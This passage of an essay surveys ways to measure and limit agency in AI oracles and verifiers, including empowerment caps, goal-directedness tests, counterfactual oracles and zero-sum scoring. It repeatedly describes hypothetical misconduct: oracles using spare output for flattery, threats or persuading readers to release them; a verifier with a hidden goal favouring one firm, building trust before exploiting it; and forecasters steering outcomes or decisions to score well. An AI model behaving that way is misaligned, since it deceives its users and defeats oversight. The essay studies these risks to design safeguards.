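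The same influence can also do harm. If the user from the first example follows the oracle's advice nine times out of ten, an oracle that always recommends the wrong option will reduce their success rate from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The channel is identical, so its capacity is still 0.531 bits. A cap low enough to prevent this harm would therefore block the helpful advice too, and no choice of $\lambda$ would penalise the harmful oracle more than the helpful one.

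The calculation still supports a moderate cap. Choosing between two options requires at most 1 bit, but 500 tokens of text can carry about 8,300 bits. If the user only needs to know which option to take, almost all of that capacity is unnecessary, and the oracle could use it for flattery, threats or instructions to a third party.

Capping an oracle's output is difficult because people often want reasons for its answers. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to ask Scientist AI why each step in an argument is justified, as scientists do when they review each other's work. An explanation lets users check an answer they would otherwise have to take on trust, but it also gives a manipulative system much more room to influence them. A cap on bits restricts honest explanation and manipulation alike, so developers would have to decide for each application whether explanations justify a higher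 cap.

### When prediction itself requires control

An oracle may also need some influence to know the answer. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) studies systems for which what they can observe depends partly on outside conditions, such as whether a camera has a clear line of sight or whether someone has given permission to open a file. Csaky calls the system's control over those conditions interface empowerment.

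The relevant result, from May 2026, rests on three main assumptions. The first is that enough observation of the right kind could remove all uncertainty about the hidden facts. The second is that such observation is possible only under certain conditions, such as when the file is open. The third is that those conditions never arise unless the system brings them about. Under these assumptions, a system that removes all its uncertainty must have more than zero interface empowerment. Otherwise, its actions would make no difference to the conditions, so the file would stay closed and some uncertainty would always remain.

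One of Csaky's test problems shows how not steering can make a system less accurate. The system has to identify one of sixteen equally likely values, but its sensor works only after a preparatory step that reveals nothing by itself. A planner that valued only the information it would gain on its next move had no reason to take that step, so it was right 6.2 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. A planner that also valued getting access to the sensor was right every time. A heavy enough penalty on control over the sensor would discourage the preparatory step.

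The theorem requires little control, since a 1-bit request to open an archive could give an oracle access to thousands of pages. It doesn't apply when people supply the evidence. Csaky describes a system that sees everything relevant at the start and identifies the hidden facts perfectly, even though its actions have no effect and its empowerment is zero. A developer could therefore keep an oracle's control over its own evidence at zero by having people choose which files to open and which experiments to run, provided they don't take the oracle's advice on those choices.

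## The objection that agency is goal-directedness, not influence

Caps and penalties limit what an oracle can bring about, whether or not it is pursuing a goal. If agency means pursuing goals, they target the wrong property, because a system can have great influence without a goal, or hardly any influence despite having one.

| | No goal | A goal |
|---|---|---|
| Much influence | A random number generator that sets the output of every power station on a grid | An AI agent that runs the grid to maximise its owner's profit |
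| Little influence | A bathroom scale | A one-bit verifier that picks its verdicts to bring about a particular outcome |

If the generator selects one of 1,024 settings every minute and the power stations follow it, its potential and effective empowerment are both 10 bits a minute. The verifier has at most 1 bit per verdict, and its effective empowerment is zero if it always gives the same answer to a given question. Empowerment therefore ranks the generator far above the verifier, although only the verifier acts to achieve a result.

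The ranking is also a poor guide to danger, because choosing whether a country goes to war can take one bit, while choosing one wallpaper from about a million takes twenty bits.

Researchers who equate agency with goal-directedness have proposed their own measures, which test for a connection between a system's actions and their results.

### One verifier, three tests

Suppose a council asks a verifier whether building firms' bids are sound, and accepts every bid the verifier approves. Out of ten bids, the verifier approves all five from a firm called Ash and rejects all five from a firm called Birch. An auditor suspects that the verifier is trying to win contracts for Ash, but perhaps Ash's bids were sound and Birch's weren't.

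Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, would have the auditor compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation describes how the system responds to each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for achieving it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

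Here $M_{\text{agent}}$ is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed behaviour, and $M_{\text{device}}$ is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device explanation could use only the triangle's last move and the square in front of it, while an agent explanation could use any balloon as the goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, it had a 99.9 per cent probability of being an agent. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to get there instead of the 36 needed. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, its probability of being an agent was below one in ten million.

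Under the agent explanation, the only unknown is how often the verifier fails to favour Ash. If all failure rates are equally likely, the probability that ten verdicts all favour Ash is 1/11. Under the device explanation, there are two unknowns, the approval rates for Ash and for Birch, and the probability of the same verdicts is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The probability that the verifier is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 77 per cent.

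This figure depends heavily on how the auditor writes the explanations. A device that follows the rule "approve Ash, reject Birch" with some error rate also has only one unknown, so comparing it with the agent would give 50 per cent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the method works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because naming a goal is then no simpler than listing the behaviour. They also object that it considers only what a system actually does, when a rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly without trying to.

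Their own test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on a strip of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time, these figures swap. If the mouse learns of the change and starts going left, it passes the test, because this shows that it was going right to get the cheese. A rock fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe became wider.

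The test can also distinguish a system's end goals from its means to them. The experimenter disconnects a variable from everything it would normally affect and checks whether the system still responds to changes in how that variable comes about. If the verifier stopped favouring Ash once contracts no longer brought in money, contracts would have been only a means to money.

To test the verifier, the council could announce that it will now reject the bids the verifier approves and accept the bids the verifier rejects. An honest verifier would keep giving the same verdicts, since the bids are as sound as before. A verifier trying to help Ash would start rejecting Ash's bids if it knew about the change.

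This proviso matters because many systems cannot learn about such changes after training. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater someone converts into a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are likewise agents only when combined with their training process. An auditor might therefore have to retrain the verifier with the effects of its verdicts reversed and see whether the verdicts change. Fornasiere and colleagues propose designing training so that the verdicts stay the same.

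The last of the three tests measures goal-directedness on a continuous scale. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log_2 \pi_{\beta}(D \mid s_D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

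The sum is over the system's decisions $D$. For each decision, $n_D$ is the number of options and $s_D$ is the information the system has. $U$ is the goal, written as a score for each outcome, and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour expected of a system pursuing that goal with competence $\beta$. For a single decision, $\pi_\beta$ gives each option $d$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$.

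Suppose that the verifier favours Ash 80 per cent of the time.

1. Choose a goal to test. Let $U$ be 1 if the council's decision favours Ash and −1 if it doesn't.
2. Work out what this goal predicts. A verifier with competence $\beta$ favours Ash with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta})$, which is one half when $\beta = 0$ and approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows.
3. Find the $\beta$ that predicts the verdicts best. Here it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which gives a probability of 0.8.
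4. Compare this prediction with guessing. Its average score is $0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx -0.722$, while guessing scores −1, so the verifier's MEG is 0.278 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse and get 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. A verifier that always favours Ash scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The table below shows the three tests and both kinds of empowerment for four verifiers. The empowerment figures are for a given bid, and the agent probabilities are for ten verdicts.

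| Verifier | Potential empowerment | Effective empowerment | Probability of being an agent | Adapts if effects are reversed | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours Ash, to win it contracts | 1 bit | 0 bits | 77% | Yes | 1 bit |
| Honest, when only Ash's bids are sound | 1 bit | 0 bits | 77% | No | 1 bit |
| Favours Ash 80% of the time, to win it contracts | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 65% | Yes | 0.28 bits |
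| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 56% | No | 0 bits |

(The 65 per cent assumes eight verdicts that favour Ash, four for each firm's bids. The 56 per cent assumes that the coin approves three of each firm's five bids.)

Empowerment measures goal-directedness poorly here. Potential empowerment is the same for all four verifiers, and effective empowerment is highest for the coin. But neither MEG nor the comparison of agents and devices distinguishes the honest verifier from the one that always favours Ash. These two verifiers give identical verdicts, so they can be distinguished only by reversing the effects.

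Different bids would also help. If half of each firm's bids were sound, an honest verifier would favour Ash only half the time and its MEG would fall to zero, while the biased verifier would still score 1 bit. But to choose revealing bids, the auditor must already suspect that the goal involves Ash.

### What MEG can and cannot rule out

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random. This evidence grows with the number of decisions. A one-bit verifier that always favours Ash scores 1 bit after one verdict and 1,000 bits after a thousand, although its bias towards Ash has not changed. MEG also counts working against a goal as much as working towards it, so a verifier that always opposed Ash would get the same scores.

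The auditor must choose which outcomes to consider. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate step, it is at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the distant outcome. So an auditor who finds no sign of any goal concerning who gets the contract need not look for goals concerning who gets the money. As with influence, an auditor who wants an upper bound should measure early. But measuring at the verdict itself is too early, because any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly directed towards giving those responses. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little.

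When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score for any goal in a chosen set, and a neural network can search for the goal that gives this score. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach a square in a small grid while the wind blew it towards a cliff. An optimal agent scored 37.8 when they supplied the true goal, but only 34.3 on average when the network had to find a goal (both in natural logarithms). The highest score over all goals can't be lower than the score for one of them, so the search probably missed the best goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness. A certificate of low agency could not rely on this score, which they warn can also be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure the outcome that the system is directed towards.

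### Tests on language models

Measures that reward success confuse wanting something with being able to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with the model's abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

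For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average of 15 centimetres, and the model measures blocks accurately enough to reach 18. If it reaches 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. The score is relative to the model's own ability, so a clumsy model that does its best can score 1 while a skilled but careless one scores 0.67.

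Everitt and colleagues first tested each of a model's abilities separately, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well the model would do if it used all of them fully, and gave it the whole task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked roughly the same on all the tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them.

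The test measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions. A high score is desirable in an assistant or a verifier, because it means that the system checks as carefully as it can. A verifier with a hidden goal could score just as high. An auditor could apply the formula to a suspected hidden goal, but would again have to know which goal to suspect.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of goals that the instructions didn't mention. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, navigate grids towards a goal square. It did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

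Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they made the key useless by removing the door, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short paths contained a useless key, and the model collected it 67 per cent of the time. Adding that key reduced the model's success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. These experiments show that an irrelevant object can attract a model, but they don't show whether the model was pursuing the key as a goal or following a habit from texts in which keys are usually worth having. Reversing the key's effects, as Kenton and colleagues' test would require, might help to distinguish these explanations.

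Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the grid. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read particular information from those numbers. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help distinguish a model that is pursuing the goal but has the wrong location for it from one that isn't pursuing it. It could also be useful with a system that behaves well only because this serves some other goal, since behavioural tests alone would not expose that goal. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and a map and a route are much easier to specify in advance than an unknown goal.

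Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using probes for regulation. They divide agency into three dimensions, none of which is influence:

- **preference rigidity**, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision across tasks
- **independent operation**, or how far it can proceed without asking people for guidance
- **goal persistence**, or how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

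Each dimension would have a probe to measure it and a slider to control it, with settings from −1 to 1. Moving a slider would shift the model's activations in the corresponding direction until the probe's reading matched the setting. Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries and impose an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

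Boddy and Joseph present no experiments and say the approach needs empirical validation. The choice of dimensions is also a problem for verifiers. A good verifier applies the same standards to every bid, no matter who submits it or how hard they argue, and this could look like high preference rigidity. A limit on rigidity might make a verifier easier to persuade without making it less agentic.

### From empowerment to getting what one wants

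Influence and goals are different properties, but a system can't achieve its goals without influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two with a chain of inequalities. They consider a person with one of $N$ possible goals and a robot that doesn't know which. The person acts over a fixed period, and $\xi$ is the resulting sequence of states. If $G$ is the goal and $A$ the person's actions, then

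$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; E$$

On the right, $E$ is closed-loop empowerment, the most influence the person's actions could have. $I(A \to \xi)$ is the directed information from the actions the person actually takes. $I(G;\xi)$ is goal revelation, or how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. $B$ is a lower bound that depends on how likely the person is to attain each goal if they pursue it.

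In the simplest case, the goals are equally likely and mutually exclusive, and the person's average success rate $c$ is at least as good as guessing. Then

$$B = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the person succeeds. With two goals and a success rate of 90 per cent, $B$ is $1 - 0.469 - 0 = 0.531$ bits. This is the same as the minimum influence an oracle needs to help a user choose correctly between two options 90 per cent of the time, and for the same reason. Someone who usually gets what they want reveals what it was.

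The inequalities hold in only one direction. Each quantity can be high while the next one down is zero.

| High | Zero | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Directed information | The person always does the same thing, though other actions would have had other results |
| Directed information | Goal revelation | The person acts at random, whatever their goal |
| Goal revelation | Lower bound from attainment | Every goal reliably leads to the wrong outcome |

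Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the gap between empowerment and revelation with a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces. One has seven switches unrelated to the person's four possible goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, so they have $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment. But they can't attain any of the goals, and the switches reveal nothing about which one they have. The other interface gives them only about 3.7 bits of empowerment, but they always attain their goal, whichever of the four it is, and the interface reveals it completely (2 bits). A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer them the switches.

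Their permutation example shows that a system can reveal a goal without attaining it. Suppose a customer wants either tea or coffee, and a drinks machine serves what they ask for 90 per cent of the time and otherwise serves nothing. Someone watching the machine learns 0.9 bits, on average, about what the customer wanted. If someone then swaps the wires, so that pressing "tea" gives coffee and vice versa, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, because mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome goes with which goal. But no customer gets the right drink, so the success rate and $B$ both fall to zero.

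Even without such contrived interfaces, the measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of them.

They proved the theorem for a human's power, which they meant robots to use as an objective. But the mathematics doesn't depend on who is acting, so an oracle can replace the human and its readers can replace the robot. This requires that the readers learn about the oracle's goal only through its answers, and that an auditor supply a list of possible goals and a model of how the oracle would pursue each one. An upper bound on the oracle's empowerment then limits how well it could attain those goals on average. For example, suppose a verifier can influence events only through one yes-or-no verdict, and the auditor lists 1,024 equally likely,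 mutually exclusive goals. This argument limits the verifier's average success rate to about 16 per cent. Counting gives a much tighter limit of about 0.2 per cent, because the two possible verdicts can reliably bring about at most two of the 1,024 outcomes.

This limits how many different goals the verifier could serve, but an oracle that acquires a goal in training needs to achieve only that one. If the goal is to get Ash a contract, a single bit may be enough to achieve it every time. The cap also limits what an auditor can learn about the oracle's goals by watching its effects, because revelation can't exceed empowerment.

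### Two replies in defence of influence

One reply to the objection is that influence is easier to bound than goal-directedness. An auditor can count a verifier's possible answers without inspecting its internals, guessing its goals or assuming that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. None of the measures of goal-directedness gives an upper bound as easily. MEG can miss a goal even when it searches for unknown ones, reversing the effects of a system's actions works only if the system can adapt, and a probe has to be given a target to look for. This is a strong argument for measuring influence when someone has to certify low agency and not just estimate it.

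The other reply is that goals without influence do little harm. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they argue that removing any one pillar of agency reduces the risk. MacDermott and colleagues prove a version of it, showing that a system's MEG is zero for any goal it can't affect. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list influence, adaptation and coherence among the dimensions of agency, and suggest that these dimensions might together provide an upper bound on goal-directedness.

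The number of answers a system can give limits how much a goal can raise the probability of harm. Suppose an oracle has $n$ possible answers, one of which leads to a disaster. An oracle that answers at random causes the disaster once in $n$ times, and one whose goal is the disaster causes it every time. The goal therefore makes the disaster 1,024 times as likely if there are 1,024 answers, but only twice as likely if there are two. More generally, no goal can make an outcome more than $n$ times as likely as random answers would, because random answering picks the answer most likely to cause that outcome once in $n$ times.

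This makes a low cap more reassuring, but the stakes still matter. If one of two verdicts would start a war, a verifier that tosses a coin already has a 50 per cent chance of starting it. That risk is unacceptable, so it is little comfort that a malicious verifier is only twice as dangerous. The number of bits limits how much danger a goal can add, but somebody still has to judge whether each possible answer would be acceptable, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's committee would do by checking its 32 answers one by one.

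The limit also covers only one answer at a time. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can form 1,024 sequences, and a system with a goal can make one of them 1,024 times as likely as coin tosses would. Unlike a random number generator, a system with a lasting goal can coordinate its verdicts, using early ones to earn trust and later ones to take advantage of it. So when a verifier is used repeatedly, a limit on each verdict is a much weaker substitute for knowing that it has no goals.

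### Whose frame of reference?

Every test so far assumes that someone has decided what the system is, what its actions are and which outcomes matter. In another 2025 paper, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency depends on such choices, so a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a frame of reference.

The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The thermostat fails by itself but passes together with its designers. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a system's real goal, their method will identify the nearest thing in the model as the goal. In the council example, an auditor who records contracts but not payments would conclude that the verifier's goal is for Ash to have contracts, even if its real goal is the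 money. MacDermott and colleagues' post describes Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden.

The result can also depend on which explanations the observer considers. In one of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. The observer judged the triangle to be almost certainly an agent if it assumed that agents could change goals, but almost certainly a device if it assumed that each agent kept one goal throughout.

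Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One reason they give is that any goal can be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry, and we can't tell which from a single run. Another reason is that the usual models treat everyone except the agent as part of a passive background. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. The same problem arises with an oracle whenever its readers try to anticipate it.

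This conclusion may be too strong. A measurement that depends on a frame can still be correct within it, as a train's speed is correct relative to the track. In the council example, reversing the effects settles whether the verdicts depend on who gets the contract. Frame-dependence does rule out a certificate that states only "this system is not an agent". The certificate would have to list the boundary, outcomes and goals that the auditor considered, and it would apply only to those.

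Frame-dependence affects the measures to different degrees.

| Measure | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices | The boundary, the candidate goals, the candidate devices and the odds at the start |
| Kenton and colleagues' test | The boundary, the variables and whether training counts as part of the system |
| MEG | The boundary, the outcomes and the set of possible goals |
| Goal revelation | The boundary, the period and the list of goals with their probabilities |
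| Empowerment | The boundary, the outcome and the horizon |
| Number of possible answers | The boundary |

Empowerment is as frame-dependent as its rivals in one respect, since changing the outcome can take an oracle's score from zero to its maximum. But the number of possible answers limits the score for every outcome and horizon, and calculating that limit requires no list of goals. Only the choice of system boundary remains open to dispute. If the council's engineer reads the verifier's verdict and then writes a twenty-page report, an auditor who draws the boundary around the software will count two possible answers, while one who includes the engineer will have to count every report the engineer could write.

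## The alternative of giving a predictor no stake in outcomes

Developers could control how training selects a predictor's answers, instead of limiting what the predictor can bring about or testing what it is aiming at. On this view, a predictor may have as much influence as its users give it, provided that training never favours an answer because of what happens after people read it. Similarly, many people may stay indoors because of a thermometer's reading on a hot day, although nobody adjusted the thermometer to have that effect.

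Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can still give it a stake in outcomes. An accurate forecast earns the same whether the news is good or bad, but a forecaster who can affect events can also be right by making the forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

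An oracle can do something similar just by publishing its answer. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes

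$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The subtracted term is zero when $p$ is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once the newspaper publishes it. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty.

Forecasters usually earn points under a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true beliefs. One example is the quadratic rule. If an event has probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

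$$S(p,q) = 2\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] - \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

If a bank run has a 90 per cent chance of happening whatever the newspaper forecasts, a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.82 on average and a forecast of 100 per cent scores 0.80, so the honest forecast does better. The result is different when readers react to the forecast.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
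|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI's best strategy is now to announce that a run on the bank is certain, even though nobody rewarded it for ruining the bank. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it causes so much panic that the outcome becomes easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error.

Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where some other forecast scores higher than the only fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.1 away from the true probabilities.

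If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, a rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small. But the rule has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained with it might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. It would also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

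A better approach is to change what training optimises. The trainer publishes a forecast of a bank run, sees how often runs follow, moves the forecast to that frequency and repeats. Each new forecast only has to match the previous result, so training does not reward changing what happens. The procedure reaches a forecast that stays accurate when published, but the starting point determines which one. From 50 per cent, the forecast moves to 47.6 per cent and eventually settles at 10 per cent. From 70 per cent, it moves to 71.8 per cent and settles at 90 per cent. Training does not select bank runs for being predictable, but it can still settle on a forecast that makes them likely.

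### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke avoids rewarding influence by scoring an answer only if nobody sees it. It works as follows.

1. The operators ask a question that a machine will be able to check later, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer for good. This "erasure" has only a small probability.
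4. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the event and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity that the question asks about, and $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because any answer with readers earns nothing. The oracle does best by giving the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads its answer.

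In some cases, this is what users need. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because a forecast above 70 per cent brings the risk down to 20, and any other forecast leaves it at 90. A forecaster that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70 per cent, the closest it can get to 90 without triggering the extra care, and this would cause the most deaths. If patients without a forecast get ordinary care, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 90 per cent. The staff would then give extra care, which would make the forecast wrong but reduce the risk to 20 per cent.

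In other cases, users need to know what will happen after a prediction is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a published prediction made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed too low. The correct published prediction for this company would have been 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

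The method also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen one time in a hundred, it needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand training examples. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. After an erasure, the operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The design fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic system that scores it.

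### Asking what would happen under each option

The hospital could also handle its problem by asking for two forecasts, one assuming the patient gets extra care and one assuming they don't. The forecast affects the patient only through the staff's decision, so a forecast that takes the decision as given can't change the outcome it predicts.

However, the predictor can still influence the decision. Suppose the staff choose whichever option has the lower forecast risk, and the predictor earns a quadratic score for its forecast on that option. If it accurately forecasts a 20 per cent risk with extra care and 90 per cent without, the staff will give extra care and it will score 0.68 on average. If it instead forecasts a 95 per cent risk with extra care, the staff won't give it, and the predictor will score 0.82 on average for its accurate forecast of 90 per cent. The false forecast doesn't lower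 its score because nobody tests it. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

Hudson solves this with two predictors, each of which receives its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, both get zero. If one forecasts that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent and the other honestly forecasts 20, the staff give extra care, because the decision rule uses the more favourable forecast for each option. The dishonest predictor scores −0.445 and the honest one 0.68, so after the subtraction they get −1.125 and 1.125. If both had been dishonest, either could have gained by switching to an honest forecast. A predictor gains nothing by steering the staff towards a more predictable option, because that raises both scores equally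 and the gain cancels out.

Hudson proves that every equilibrium of this contest leads to the option the decision maker would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. The contest gives them a positive reason to be honest only about the option the decision maker takes. They merely gain nothing by lying about the other options.

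Hudson tested the idea in a simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method designed to let the network learn from its effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the network made the most accurate forecasts for whichever action was chosen, because it had learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose early on and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different copies of a network reduced the manipulation faster, and by more, than just removing the incentive for it.

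### Training a predictor to explain its data

The counterfactual oracle and the zero-sum contest both assume a predictor that seeks a high score, and they set up the scoring so that it gains nothing from manipulation. Bengio and colleagues instead want a training process that is unlikely to produce such a predictor. Their Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of records, and nothing that happened after its release would affect that training run.

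The records need careful preparation, called contextualization. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a report that someone claimed it. For example, the dataset could include the fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but it would not include the claim itself as a fact.

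This is supposed to stop the predictor from picking up human goals. A network that learns to continue human text has to write as ambitious or frightened people do, whereas one that learns to explain the text can treat the ambition or fear as a fact about the writer. Training also makes the predictor include a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. Users should then be able to ask how likely a claim is to be true, not just how likely people are to make it.

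The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $P_0$ gives the probabilities before any data and favours simpler theories, $D_n$ is the set of $n$ records, and $P_n(y \mid x)$ is the resulting probability of $y$ given $x$. The training loss is zero only if all the predictor's answers match the posterior. The posterior may be wrong if the data are poor, but the starting probabilities, the data and the question determine it completely, which leaves no room for a preference about what happens next.

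To deal with performative prediction, Bengio and colleagues separate forecasting from publishing. The predictor answers questions such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper publishes 60 per cent?" Ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast $q$ that would still be right after publication:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

$Q$ is the predictor, and "do" means that $q$ is deliberately published, not just observed. For the bank, the scaffold would find 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and could choose 10 under a written rule to pick the safest. Somebody still has to decide how to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies, but auditors can now read the rule for that choice.

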